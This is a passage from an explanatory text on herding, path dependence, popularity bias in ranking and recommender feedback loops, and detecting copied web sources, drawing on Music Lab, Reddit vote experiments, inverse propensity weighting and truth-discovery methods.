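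The researchers measured herding by how closely the amounts of successive contributions matched. They used a span of five contributions because the page displayed the last five by default. Herding alone didn't predict whether the borrower repaid. More herding went with more repayment when the lenders had a good record of picking loans that borrowers repaid, and with more defaults when they had a poor record. Based on the fitted coefficients, this relationship reverses at an average past success rate of about 58%.

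The result makes sense, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Adding herding to a model that already included the lenders' records barely improved its predictions. The median herding score was almost exactly zero, so a typical loan showed no sign of copying by this measure. Two lenders may also put in $50 each simply because it is a round number. And the main analysis used the average record of everyone who lent, so it doesn't establish that the successful lenders were the ones being copied.

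Dambanemuya and colleagues call herding rational when it leads to a loan that the borrower repays, and irrational when the loan defaults. They take this distinction from Zhang and Liu's earlier work on Prosper, which also contrasts learning from others with merely imitating them. Judging by the outcome is convenient because platforms record defaults but not lenders' reasoning, but it confuses good reasoning with good luck. In the app example, everyone in a wrong cascade has reasoned correctly. Someone who copies the last contribution without looking at anything may still back a borrower who repays the loan. **Rational herding** is better understood as copying that makes sense given what a person knows at the time, and **irrational herding** as copying that doesn't.

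### Which online choices fit the model

Downloading an unfamiliar app fits the cascade model fairly well. People arrive one after another, have some idea of their own about the app's quality, see what others did but not why, and make a yes-or-no choice. Nearly everyone wants software that works. Lending on Prosper fits less well, because lenders also chose how much to lend and could look up each other's records. But they too had to decide long before they knew the result.

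Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that in their basic model, visitors don't need to see the whole sequence of choices, only the number of people who adopted minus the number who declined. A Reddit score, upvotes minus downvotes, is roughly this kind of number. Most download and like counts omit the people who declined. An app with 1,000 downloads may have been considered by 1,100 people or by 100,000, and the count is much stronger evidence that the app is good if it was 1,100. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck studied this problem with cascade experiments in which participants saw how many predecessors had invested, but not how many had declined or what their own place in the queue was.

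Voting on Reddit differs from the model in other ways. A voter gains little by being right, and there may be no right answer about a joke or a holiday photograph. Glenski and colleagues found that many people vote without opening the post. These voters have little private information to ignore.

Product reviews fit the cascade model even less well, because buyers explain their reasons and report how things turned out. Cascades can still happen if people stop trying the alternatives. Messaging services and online games with many players are a poor fit because people benefit directly from choosing what others have chosen, so a large crowd may form without anyone inferring quality from others' choices.

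Another simplification in the model is that everyone in the queue considers the app. On a real site, an app with few downloads may be so far down the list that the next visitor never sees it. An early lead can then grow even if nobody treats the download count as evidence of quality.

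## How visible popularity makes an early lead last

The standard model of a self-reinforcing lead is the **Pólya urn**. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red. The balls could stand for downloads of two equally good apps, on a site where an app with twice as many downloads is twice as likely to be downloaded next.

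The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. After 1,000 draws, one more ball changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But chance determines where the share settles. In three draws, for example, the probability of red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with two reds have the same probability, which makes 1/4 in all. The probabilities of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. The pattern holds for any number of draws:

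**chance of exactly k reds in n draws = 1 / (n + 1)**

Red's final share is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. By contrast, the share of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is nearly always between 45% and 55%.

Early draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority, whereas the thousandth draw hardly matters. This is path dependence, and it occurs even though the colours don't differ in quality. In 40% of urns, one colour ends up with more than 80% of the balls. An analyst who saw such a split in download counts would probably conclude that the leading app was better.

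People don't usually copy in exact proportion to popularity, and the outcome depends on how strongly popularity influences them. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a market with two products in which each customer consults three earlier customers, picked at random, and follows the majority with probability *p*. If *p* is below 5/6, the market always drifts back to an even split. Above 5/6, one product gains a lasting lead. At *p* = 0.9, the split is about 85% to 15%, and which product leads depends on chance.

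### Music Lab

A real market has only one history, so nobody can check whether a hit song would become a hit again if the market started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, solved this problem by running several versions of the same market in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

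A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others, split among eight "worlds", also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately. A song's popularity in the independent group served as the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to people who couldn't see what others had chosen.

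The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, the songs appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded songs came first. Each world had about 700 participants.

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's success as its market share, meaning its fraction of all the downloads in its world. They used these shares to calculate two measures:

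- **Inequality** is the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap in market share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song gets all the downloads.
- **Unpredictability** is the gap between a song's market shares in two different worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all 48 songs. A song with 8% of the downloads in one world and 3% in another has a gap of five percentage points for that pair.

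Some differences between worlds would arise by luck even if nobody copied. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world, and compared the halves.

In both experiments, song popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's share varied more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were stronger in the experiment with the ranked list. The most appealing songs still seldom flopped and the least appealing seldom became hits, but otherwise Salganik and colleagues found that a song of any given quality could end up almost anywhere. The best songs varied most in market share, while middling songs varied most in rank.

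The markets were small. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none. In the first experiment, each world had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few enthusiasts could make a visible difference. But inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end, and the researchers thought that more participants would probably not have changed the results much.

### Counts or position?

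In the second experiment, sorting the songs by downloads made the counts more noticeable, as the researchers intended, but it also put popular songs at the top of the page, where more people would see them. The share of female participants was also higher, at 74% compared with 36% in the first experiment.

Later experiments tried to separate the effect of position from that of social influence. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence, Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking contributed more to unpredictability, and Antenore and colleagues found no evidence that social influence had any effect. Position can't fully explain the Music Lab results, however, because the download counts also increased inequality and unpredictability in the first experiment, where the order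 was random.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data by treating each download as two decisions, first whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. Other people's choices affected the first decision but not the second. If so, downloads per listen should measure a song's appeal better than total downloads. The supplement to the original paper supports this with a correlation of 0.87 between songs' average ratings and their downloads per listen. As with clicks per viewer, though, analysts can't calculate this ratio from totals alone.

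Path dependence makes success hard to predict beforehand but easier to predict after the first choices have been made. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) explores this difference. In the Pólya urn, nobody can forecast the final share before the first draw, but the share after 100 draws is usually within ten percentage points of the final share. A program that picks winners from their first few hundred downloads may therefore be very accurate even if it recognizes quality poorly.

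### False counts and older listeners

In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity could become real. They let download counts build up in two worlds and then reversed the rankings, so that the most popular song took the count and place of the least popular, the second traded with the 47th, and so on. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* recounts that some songs then became popular because they appeared to be, but the best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, and popularity matched appeal less closely.

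The original participants were mostly young Americans, who might be unusually keen to follow the charts. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people from a different pool. Of these, 63% were in the oldest age band, compared with 22% and 10% in the first two experiments. The new participants also had different tastes in music, but the results were similar for both individuals and the market as a whole.

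### Planting a single vote

In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a live website similar to Reddit. They gave randomly chosen new comments one upvote or one downvote and left others alone. The added upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, but the downvote had no lasting effect.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains why. A comment with a planted downvote attracted more downvotes than an untouched comment, but the increase in upvotes was larger, as if other users wanted to make up for the unfair vote. The net effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Muchnik and his colleagues thought that planted votes of either kind drew in more voters, who generally preferred to vote up.

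Glenski and Weninger (2016) got different results on Reddit itself in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Every two minutes, one program picked a new post and another picked a new comment on a post that was gaining popularity. Each item received an upvote, a downvote or no vote after a random delay of up to an hour. The researchers recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

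| Where the researchers planted the vote | Effect of an upvote on the average score | Effect of a downvote on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the site similar to Reddit | +25% | No significant change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | −37% |

The planted upvote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. This is a relative increase, so if 100 posts in 10,000 would otherwise have reached that score, about 125 would with the upvote.

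The two sites probably gave different results for downvotes because they ordered comments differently. The site Muchnik and his colleagues studied put the newest comments first, so a downvote changed a comment's score but not its position, and anyone who thought the vote unfair could still see the comment and vote it up. On Reddit, a downvote also moves a comment below other comments. By default, Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments on a post, so a downvoted comment could be hidden from users who would have voted it up.

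Exposure may also explain why upvotes helped Reddit posts. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points even if nobody pays attention to its score. Glenski and Weninger are confident that this accounts for most of the increase. But they didn't measure how many people saw each post or record where the comments appeared, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The site Muchnik and his colleagues studied also let users befriend one another, which could have affected how they voted.

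### Scores dominated by a few hits

Averages are a poor guide to Reddit scores because a few posts get thousands of points while at least half get two or fewer. If 990 posts score 2 and ten score 3,000, the average is about 32. If one of the low-scoring posts had also reached 3,000, the average would be about 35, or 9% higher. Glenski and Weninger had about 31,000 posts in each group, so a single hit changed the average much less, but their percentages still depend heavily on the highest-scoring posts.

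They therefore also used tests based on the ranks or the whole distribution of scores, so that a few enormous scores couldn't dominate the result. These tests confirmed that upvotes helped posts and downvotes hurt them. The tests also detected a difference between upvoted and untouched comments, and the upvoted ones scored higher on a logarithmic scale. An upvote may therefore have helped some comments, even though it made no significant difference to the average score.

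The Reddit paper gives two sizes for its comment sample, 128,316 in the introduction and 96,486 in the methods section. The smaller number is more likely to be right, because it equals the sum of the three groups. Also, at one sample every two minutes, the stated dates of 1 September 2013 to 31 January 2014 allow only about 110,000 samples.

### Whether early leads fade

An early lead fades if people follow the crowd too weakly to maintain the leading option's share. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) makes this its main argument. In one of its examples, only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but 95% of the first people to choose happen to pick it. Suppose the next person's chance of choosing A is halfway between these figures, at 55%. The crowd has made A much more likely to be chosen, but its share still falls because 55% is below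 95%. As the share falls, the pressure to choose A weakens, and the share moves back towards 15%.

The recovery can be very slow, because the early choices remain in the total. If the 95% applies to the first 100 people and everyone afterwards follows the halfway rule, A loses its majority after about 520 people but still has about 23% of all choices after 10,000. An analyst who uses the total at that point will overestimate A's appeal by about half. Recent choices would give a better estimate, though still a somewhat inflated one.

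To test the argument, van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments. In one, researchers gave donations to random projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Projects that received four planted donations later attracted about eight times as many donations as those that received none. But they attracted fewer than twice as many as projects that received one, and were no more likely to reach their funding goals. In another experiment, people saw either that over a million others had signed a petition or that fewer than 100 had. Seeing the larger number raised the share willing to sign only from 62% to 67%.

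He also split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the ranking in the independent group. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the experiment with the random grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost equal to the 0.79 expected if people had ignored the counts. With the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the expected 0.75. Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete in both experiments, but this seems too generous for the ranked list, which is closer to how most websites work.

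The experiment with swapped counts gives his argument stronger support. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had given the less appealing song the higher count, and each time the more appealing one then gained ground. Later participants downloaded even the song that had gone from first place to last more often than the one it had swapped with, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

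van de Rijt then ran an experiment with seven choices between two options, such as two paintings or two songs. He gave the less appealing option a false start of about 110 choices to 10, and 3,500 people then chose in turn. The more appealing option eventually took the lead in every case. However, participants always saw both options. He explicitly excludes situations where people have trouble finding the unpopular choice, as they often do on a ranked page.

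### When a small lead is enough

An inferior option can stay ahead if people respond to which option is leading rather than to the size of its lead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe the chance that the next person chooses option A as a function of A's current share. They compare *d*, the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular, with *M*, the jump in A's chance when A goes from just behind to just ahead.

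Suppose people choose A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time when the two are tied, so *d* is 0.10. Suppose also that *M* is 0.20 and that people ignore the size of the lead. A's chance of being chosen is then 35% when it is behind and 55% when it is ahead. If A happens to have 51% of the choices so far, the next person has a 55% chance of choosing it, so its lead tends to grow. Its share settles at 55% unless it loses the lead while the margin is still small.

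Gelastopoulos and colleagues call a lasting majority for the less appealing option "lock-in", and proved that it is always possible when *M* is greater than *d*. They also found a lower limit on how often it happens:

**chance of lock-in ≥ 2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]**

In the example, this is about 13%. B usually wins, and its share then settles at 65%. In both cases, the count does not return to the 45–55 split that people would produce if they ignored which option was leading.

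Both sides of this debate define self-correction as the better option ending up ahead. That standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which app to download. But an analyst who wants to know how many people prefer each app needs accurate shares, and those can be wrong even when the better app wins.

The researchers tested their theory on 57 questions from three earlier experiments: the seven from van de Rijt, 30 quiz questions and 20 political statements. For the political statements, participants learned whether Democrats or Republicans in their group were more likely to agree. When *M* was greater than *d*, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 28 of 29 questions. When it wasn't, this happened for only five of 26. Two questions had too little data to classify.

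These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Lock-in occurred for 19 of the 20 political statements, where participants never saw how small a lead was. A bestseller badge can similarly look the same whether a book is ahead by ten copies or 10,000. Lock-in never occurred in van de Rijt's experiment, which mostly asked about matters of taste. People have less reason to follow a majority about which painting they like than about a geometry problem they can't solve, and the quiz's geometry questions did produce especially large jumps.

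The match between theory and data is impressive, but the main analysis used the same trials to estimate the jumps and to test for lock-in. When Gelastopoulos and colleagues used separate data for the two steps, they found only moderate support for the theory. Some quiz trials had just 100 participants, so the less appealing answer might have lost its lead with more.

The theory also covers only two options, whereas a website may rank thousands. On a ranked page, an item that overtakes a rival by one vote moves up a place and gains exposure, which could produce a jump even if nobody reads the counts. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that unpredictability depends on how a site uses popularity. In its model, social influence always makes the market more efficient if the site ranks products by quality instead of by downloads. But a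 site has to estimate quality, and much of its evidence comes from clicks and downloads that its own ranking influenced.

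## How ranking systems learn from clicks they caused

Most sites judge items by what users click, and users mostly click what the site has shown them. This creates a **training feedback loop**. A program ranks the items, and users mainly see the ones near the top and click some of them. The site logs the clicks as training data, the examples from which the program learns what people want, and the retrained program produces the next ranking. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that even small distortions compound as the loop repeats. One common result is **popularity bias**, in which the system favours already popular items more than users' preferences warrant.

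### Three rounds with two equal articles

Suppose a news site has two articles, A and B, and anyone who sees either one has a 10% chance of clicking on it. At first the site shows them in random order, and by luck A gets 12 clicks and B gets 9. The site then puts A at the top of the page, where 60% of visitors see it, and B far down, where 6% do. Each round brings 1,000 visitors.

| | Total clicks on A | Total clicks on B | A's share |
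|---|---|---|---|
| Before ranking | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| After round 1 | 72 | 15 | 83% |
| After round 2 | 132 | 21 | 86% |
| After round 3 | 192 | 27 | 88% |

A's lead has grown from three clicks to 165, and A now appears seven times as appealing as B in the click data. On this site, a lead of any size puts an item in the top place and gives it ten times the exposure, whereas a small lead in the Pólya urn gives only a small advantage in the next draw.

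B can't overtake A, however good it is. Only 60 people see B each round, so even if they all clicked, it would just match A's 60 clicks. The click counts would never show that B was the better article.

### More alike but no better off

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this feedback loop with 100 users. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item based on its appeal and its place in their list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen instead.

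The researchers tested four common ways of recommending items: by overall popularity, by the user's interests, by friends' choices, and by matrix factorization, which predicts a user's choices from patterns across all users. They compared these with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true preferences.

To measure how alike users' choices became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They subtracted the overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

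When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they were retrained at every step, all four methods pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without giving users more of what they liked. The users who got the least value from their choices had generally become the most like their nearest neighbour.

The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, so they could learn very little about quality from recommendations. Real recommendations may be more useful when people are choosing among unfamiliar songs or books. But users had this prior knowledge in both versions of the simulation, so it doesn't explain why repeated training made them so much more alike.

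Chaney and colleagues also point out that testing recommenders on old clicks favours new systems that resemble the one running at the time, because that system partly shaped the clicks.

### When ranking by popularity helps

Good items do tend to attract more clicks, so popularity can be a useful guide. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, modelled a market of 1,000 items to find out when it helps. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, which determines how often people would choose it if they couldn't see what was popular. Each choice depends on popularity with probability β, and on quality otherwise. When popularity decides, the chance of choosing an item depends on its popularity rank *r*:

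**chance of choosing the item at rank r ∝ 1 / r^α**

The exponent α represents how hard it is to explore the list. At α = 0, rank makes no difference. At α = 1, people are a tenth as likely to choose the tenth item as the first, and at α = 2, a hundredth as likely.

If quality decides every choice, the chosen items have an average quality of 2/3. If popularity decides every choice, the average is 1/2, no better than picking at random. What happens in between depends on α:

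- **Below 1,** popularity only does harm. People spread their popularity-based choices so widely that these add little but noise. At α = 0 and β = 0.3, for example, the average quality is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 0.62.
- **Around 1,** some popularity bias helps. Average quality is highest when popularity decides about 30% of choices.
- **Well above 1,** popularity tends to do harm again, because people crowd onto a few early leaders before the better items have had time to rise.

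Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest estimating α from how quickly engagement falls with position. By this method, the fourfold gap that Glenski and colleagues found between the top and tenth posts on Reddit gives an α of at most about 0.6, which is below the helpful range.

However, popularity is probably a better guide than the model implies. When the model's users choose by quality, they choose from all 1,000 items as if they had examined every one. Real visitors can't examine them all, so a site without any popularity ranking would do worse than the model predicts.

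To use popularity sensibly, a site also has to know what caused it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system recommended it.

### Dividing clicks by exposure

**Inverse propensity weighting** tries to remove the system's own contribution by dividing each click by the item's exposure, which statisticians call its propensity:

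**corrected clicks = clicks / exposure**

In each round of the news example, A got 60 clicks at 60% exposure and B got 6 clicks at 6% exposure. Both corrected counts are 100, the number of clicks each article would have received if all 1,000 visitors had seen it, so the site no longer has a reason to prefer A.

In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) trained search engines by giving more weight to clicks on results that people were unlikely to have seen. They needed to know how likely a result was to be seen only if people had clicked it, so they didn't have to guess whether people had noticed the others.

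To estimate exposure, the researchers ran an experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. Suppose a result gets clicks in 10% of searches when it is first and 2% when the swap puts it tenth. Since the result is the same, tenth place must have a fifth of the exposure of first place. Knowing the ratio is enough, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

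They then trained two ranking programs on 21 days of clicks, one with the weights and one without, and mixed their results on the same page. The weighted program attracted more clicks in 95 searches and fewer in 60, and the two tied in 102. In tests with simulated clicks, the unweighted program did better when there was little data but hardly improved with more, while the weighted one approached the performance of a program trained on full human judgements. Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting in their simulation, and early results showed it could make users better off and less alike.

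Swaps give some people worse results while the experiment runs. Sites can instead use a **click model**, which estimates each result's exposure and relevance together from ordinary logs. This is difficult if the same results always appear in the same places, because the model can't separate the effect of relevance on clicks from the effect of position.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) considers this as one explanation for the finding that models designed to correct for position rank results less well as the system that collected the clicks gets better. Estimates from real search logs can also be implausible. In *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), the learned exposures didn't fall steadily from the top of the page to the bottom. The researchers used click rates at each position instead, but these also depend on how good the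 results there are.

### Where the correction fails

The method is unreliable for items that people almost never see, and it can't help with items nobody sees, because they have no clicks to correct. If only one visitor in 1,000 sees an article, its corrected count is either 0 or 1,000. Even when 6% of visitors see B, chance typically moves its corrected count by about 40 in either direction, compared with about 12 for A.

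A common remedy is to cap the weights, for example by treating any exposure below 5% as 5%. This makes the estimates steadier but undervalues items that few people see. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small exposures was tolerable, but underestimating them could do real harm.

The method also fails when people trust the ranking. Suppose that 5% of the people who see A at the top and don't want it click anyway, because they assume the site put it first for a reason. Of the 600 people who see A, 60 want it and 540 don't, so it gets 60 + 27 = 87 clicks. Dividing by 60% gives 145, while B, which gets no extra clicks of this kind, still has 100. The correction makes A look 45% better than B, although the two articles are equally good.

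Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no set of weights can fix this in general. An article that nobody wants would still get 30 clicks at the top, and no weight can turn those into zero without also erasing the clicks on good articles. Their solution is to subtract the clicks due to trust before dividing:

**corrected clicks = (clicks − clicks an unwanted item would get) / (exposure × extra chance of a click if the viewer wants the item)**

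For A, this is (87 − 30) / (0.6 × 0.95) = 100. But the site has to know how often people click out of trust, and its logs don't record why anyone clicked.

When a ranking is based on earlier clicks, users who trust it are following earlier users, even if the page displays no counts. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for how likely users were to see each result, but not for how other people's choices influenced them after they saw it.

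Results from Baidu, a large Chinese search engine, are less encouraging than those from the scientific one. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) tested standard corrections on Baidu's logs. The corrections reliably improved predictions of what users would click, but didn't consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. Experts and users may want different things, so the corrections may have helped in ways the experts' judgements didn't measure. Still, a system that predicts clicks well hasn't necessarily learned which results are good.

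### Feedback in working recommenders

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a working recommender, so most evidence about the loop comes from simulations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a rare exception, a randomized experiment on a Chinese short-video platform in 2022. For about a week, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, making them more likely to appear in some users' feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user received at most one boosted reminder.

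The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 15% that week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, game videos' share of recommendations was higher than in the control group by about 4% of its usual level, and the share of videos about books was lower by about 2%.

Luo and colleagues think the system had shown some people too few celebrity videos to learn that those people liked them. The reminders produced the missing data, and the system changed its recommendations. If so, this is the reverse of the news site's problem with B, because a brief boost revealed demand that the usual ranking had hidden.

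The experiment shows that a tiny change to the feed can have lasting effects, but the researchers didn't observe any retraining. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games' share did. The system also uses the time of day, so people who had started staying up later might have received different videos anyway.

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Moro, 2026) simulated recommendations of places to eat, using records of people's movements in four American metropolitan areas. With every algorithm, at least a fifth of the venues stopped getting any visits, and retraining caused more than half of this loss. Ranking less popular venues higher reduced the loss.

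Popularity bias can also come from the mathematics of training. Many recommenders represent each user and item as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. They score an item by the dot product of the two vectors, which depends on the item vector's length as well as its direction. Atamanyuk (2026) proved in *Theoretical Grounds for Popularity Bias in Two-Tower Models Trained with Cosine-Based Loss* that, under certain common training settings, each update moves an item's vector at right angles to itself, which by Pythagoras's theorem always makes the vector longer.

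Popular items appear more often in the training data, so their vectors get more updates. If an item's vector starts with length 1 and each update moves it by 0.1 in a random direction, its length is about 1.05 after ten updates and 1.41 after 100. The item with 100 updates then scores about 35% higher, even if both items suit the user equally well.

### Recommenders built on large language models

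A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, can draw on information about films and books from its training before it receives any of a site's clicks, which might make it less dependent on clicks that the site's own rankings caused. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such models often show less popularity bias than traditional recommenders when used without further training, but can also amplify it.

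In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) found that the effect depends on how the language model is used. They simulated five rounds of recommendations for films, books and local businesses, assuming that users accepted every recommendation, and retrained the systems on the results. When a language model wrote user profiles or generated extra training data, the recommendations favoured popular items more than people's real choices did.

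When a language model chose the items itself, the bias stayed about the same or fell slightly. This may be partly because 4% to 13% of the items it recommended weren't in the data. The model was small and from 2022, so newer models may make far fewer such mistakes.

The bias towards popular items generally grew from the first round to the last across the systems tested. Park and colleagues call the simulation a stress test because real users ignore many recommendations. When they replaced half of the accepted recommendations with people's real choices, the biases were generally weaker. On the film data, the model that chose items itself also got 24% better over the five rounds at finding films people had actually picked, while it had got up to 6% worse without the real choices.

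## How copied content passes for independent evidence

Websites copy each other's text much as people copy each other's choices, and an analyst can easily mistake the copies for independent evidence. Suppose a news agency writes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913. Forty newspapers print the article, readers repost it, and other sites scrape and republish it, sometimes after a program has reworded it. Eventually 500 pages give the date as 1931, while 20 give the right date because their writers checked the city's records. A data-mining program that picks the most common answer will choose 1931, even though all 500 pages got that date, directly or indirectly, from the same article.

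A website's name often doesn't show where its text came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They looked for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and found long matches in over 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. These documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of them came from a known government or news site, so an analyst who sorted pages by publisher would have missed most of the copying.

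The people who collect web pages also add copies. FineWeb, another training collection, combines many crawls, which are automated sweeps that save pages from the web. Its makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li, Haider and colleagues (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual sister collection. Removing duplicates across the whole set would have left 58 million. Many of the extra records are presumably the same page saved on different dates.

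### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Computer scientists call the task of choosing between conflicting claims **truth discovery**. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for doing this when some websites copy others without saying so. In its opening example, five sites list the employers of five researchers, and only the first site is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth sites have copied the third, with a few mistakes. Together these three sites form a majority that is wrong about three researchers. Ignoring the two copiers corrects two of these errors. For the third, the remaining sites each give a different answer, and the method picks the one from the site with the best record on the other researchers.

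Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because accurate sites give the same correct answers. But most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sites rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose each site is right 80% of the time when it works alone, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes 80% of its answers from another site and finds the rest itself. Two independent sites each give any particular wrong answer 2% of the time, so they give the same wrong answer on 10 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4%, of questions. If one site copies the other, they share an error whenever a copied answer is wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of questions, plus a tiny share where the copier finds the same wrong answer itself.

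| What the two sites give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Two sources are about 40 times as likely to give the same wrong answer when one copies the other as when they are independent, but only 1.2 times as likely to give the same right answer. They are five times as likely to disagree when they are independent as when one copies the other.

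Each question's ratio multiplies the odds that one site copied the other. Suppose one pair of sites in ten involves copying, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If two sites share ten right answers, the chance of copying rises to only about 41%. If they share eight right answers and two wrong ones, it rises above 99%.

Dong and colleagues then reduce the copiers' votes instead of discarding them, because a copier finds some answers itself. In this example, if two sites certainly copied a third, each copier's vote counts for 0.2. The three sites together have 1.4 votes, so two independent sites outvote them with 2.

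Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are wrong, and vice versa, so the method starts with a guess and updates the two estimates in turn.

### What copy detection misses

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copy detection works poorly when the copied site is accurate. If 50 sites copy an accurate encyclopedia, they share few errors that would reveal the copying, and an analyst may count them as 50 independent confirmations. This does little harm except where the encyclopedia is wrong.

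Popular misconceptions can make independent sources look as if they copied each other. Many people independently believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If half of all errors in the worked example fell on one wrong answer, two sources would be only about eight times as likely to share that answer if one copied the other, not 40 times. Dong and colleagues extend their model to allow for popular wrong answers.

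A site that copies only a little is also harder to catch. If it copies 10% of its answers, a shared error is only about six times more likely than if the sites were independent. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) suggests comparing a site's accuracy on the questions where it agrees with another site to its accuracy on the rest. If the two differ greatly, the site has probably copied part of its data.

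Sometimes two sites copy a source that the analyst never collected, such as a press release or a page that blocks crawlers. The formula can still detect that the sites are linked, because they share the source's errors, but it can't identify the original. Missing originals may be becoming more common. Li and colleagues attribute a sharp drop in pages from independent public broadcasters in late 2024 and 2025 to publishers opting out of crawls. Copies of the broadcasters' reports on other sites may still be crawled.

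The method's biggest limitation is that it needs many answers from each site. In a breaking news story, hundreds of sites may agree on a single disputed claim and have little else in common. Their agreement is strong evidence of copying if the claim is false and weak evidence if it is true, but the analyst is still trying to find out whether it is true.

### Duplicates in the text that trains language models

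Dong and colleagues compare facts, so paraphrasing doesn't matter once the facts are extracted. Developers of large language models work with billions of pages of ordinary text and mostly compare wording. They remove duplicates to save computing power and stop models from reproducing text word for word.

Exact copies are easy to remove. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a first pass that removed about 17% of documents, leaving 40 billion. According to *Merlin* (2026), Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorization to about a tenth of its previous level.

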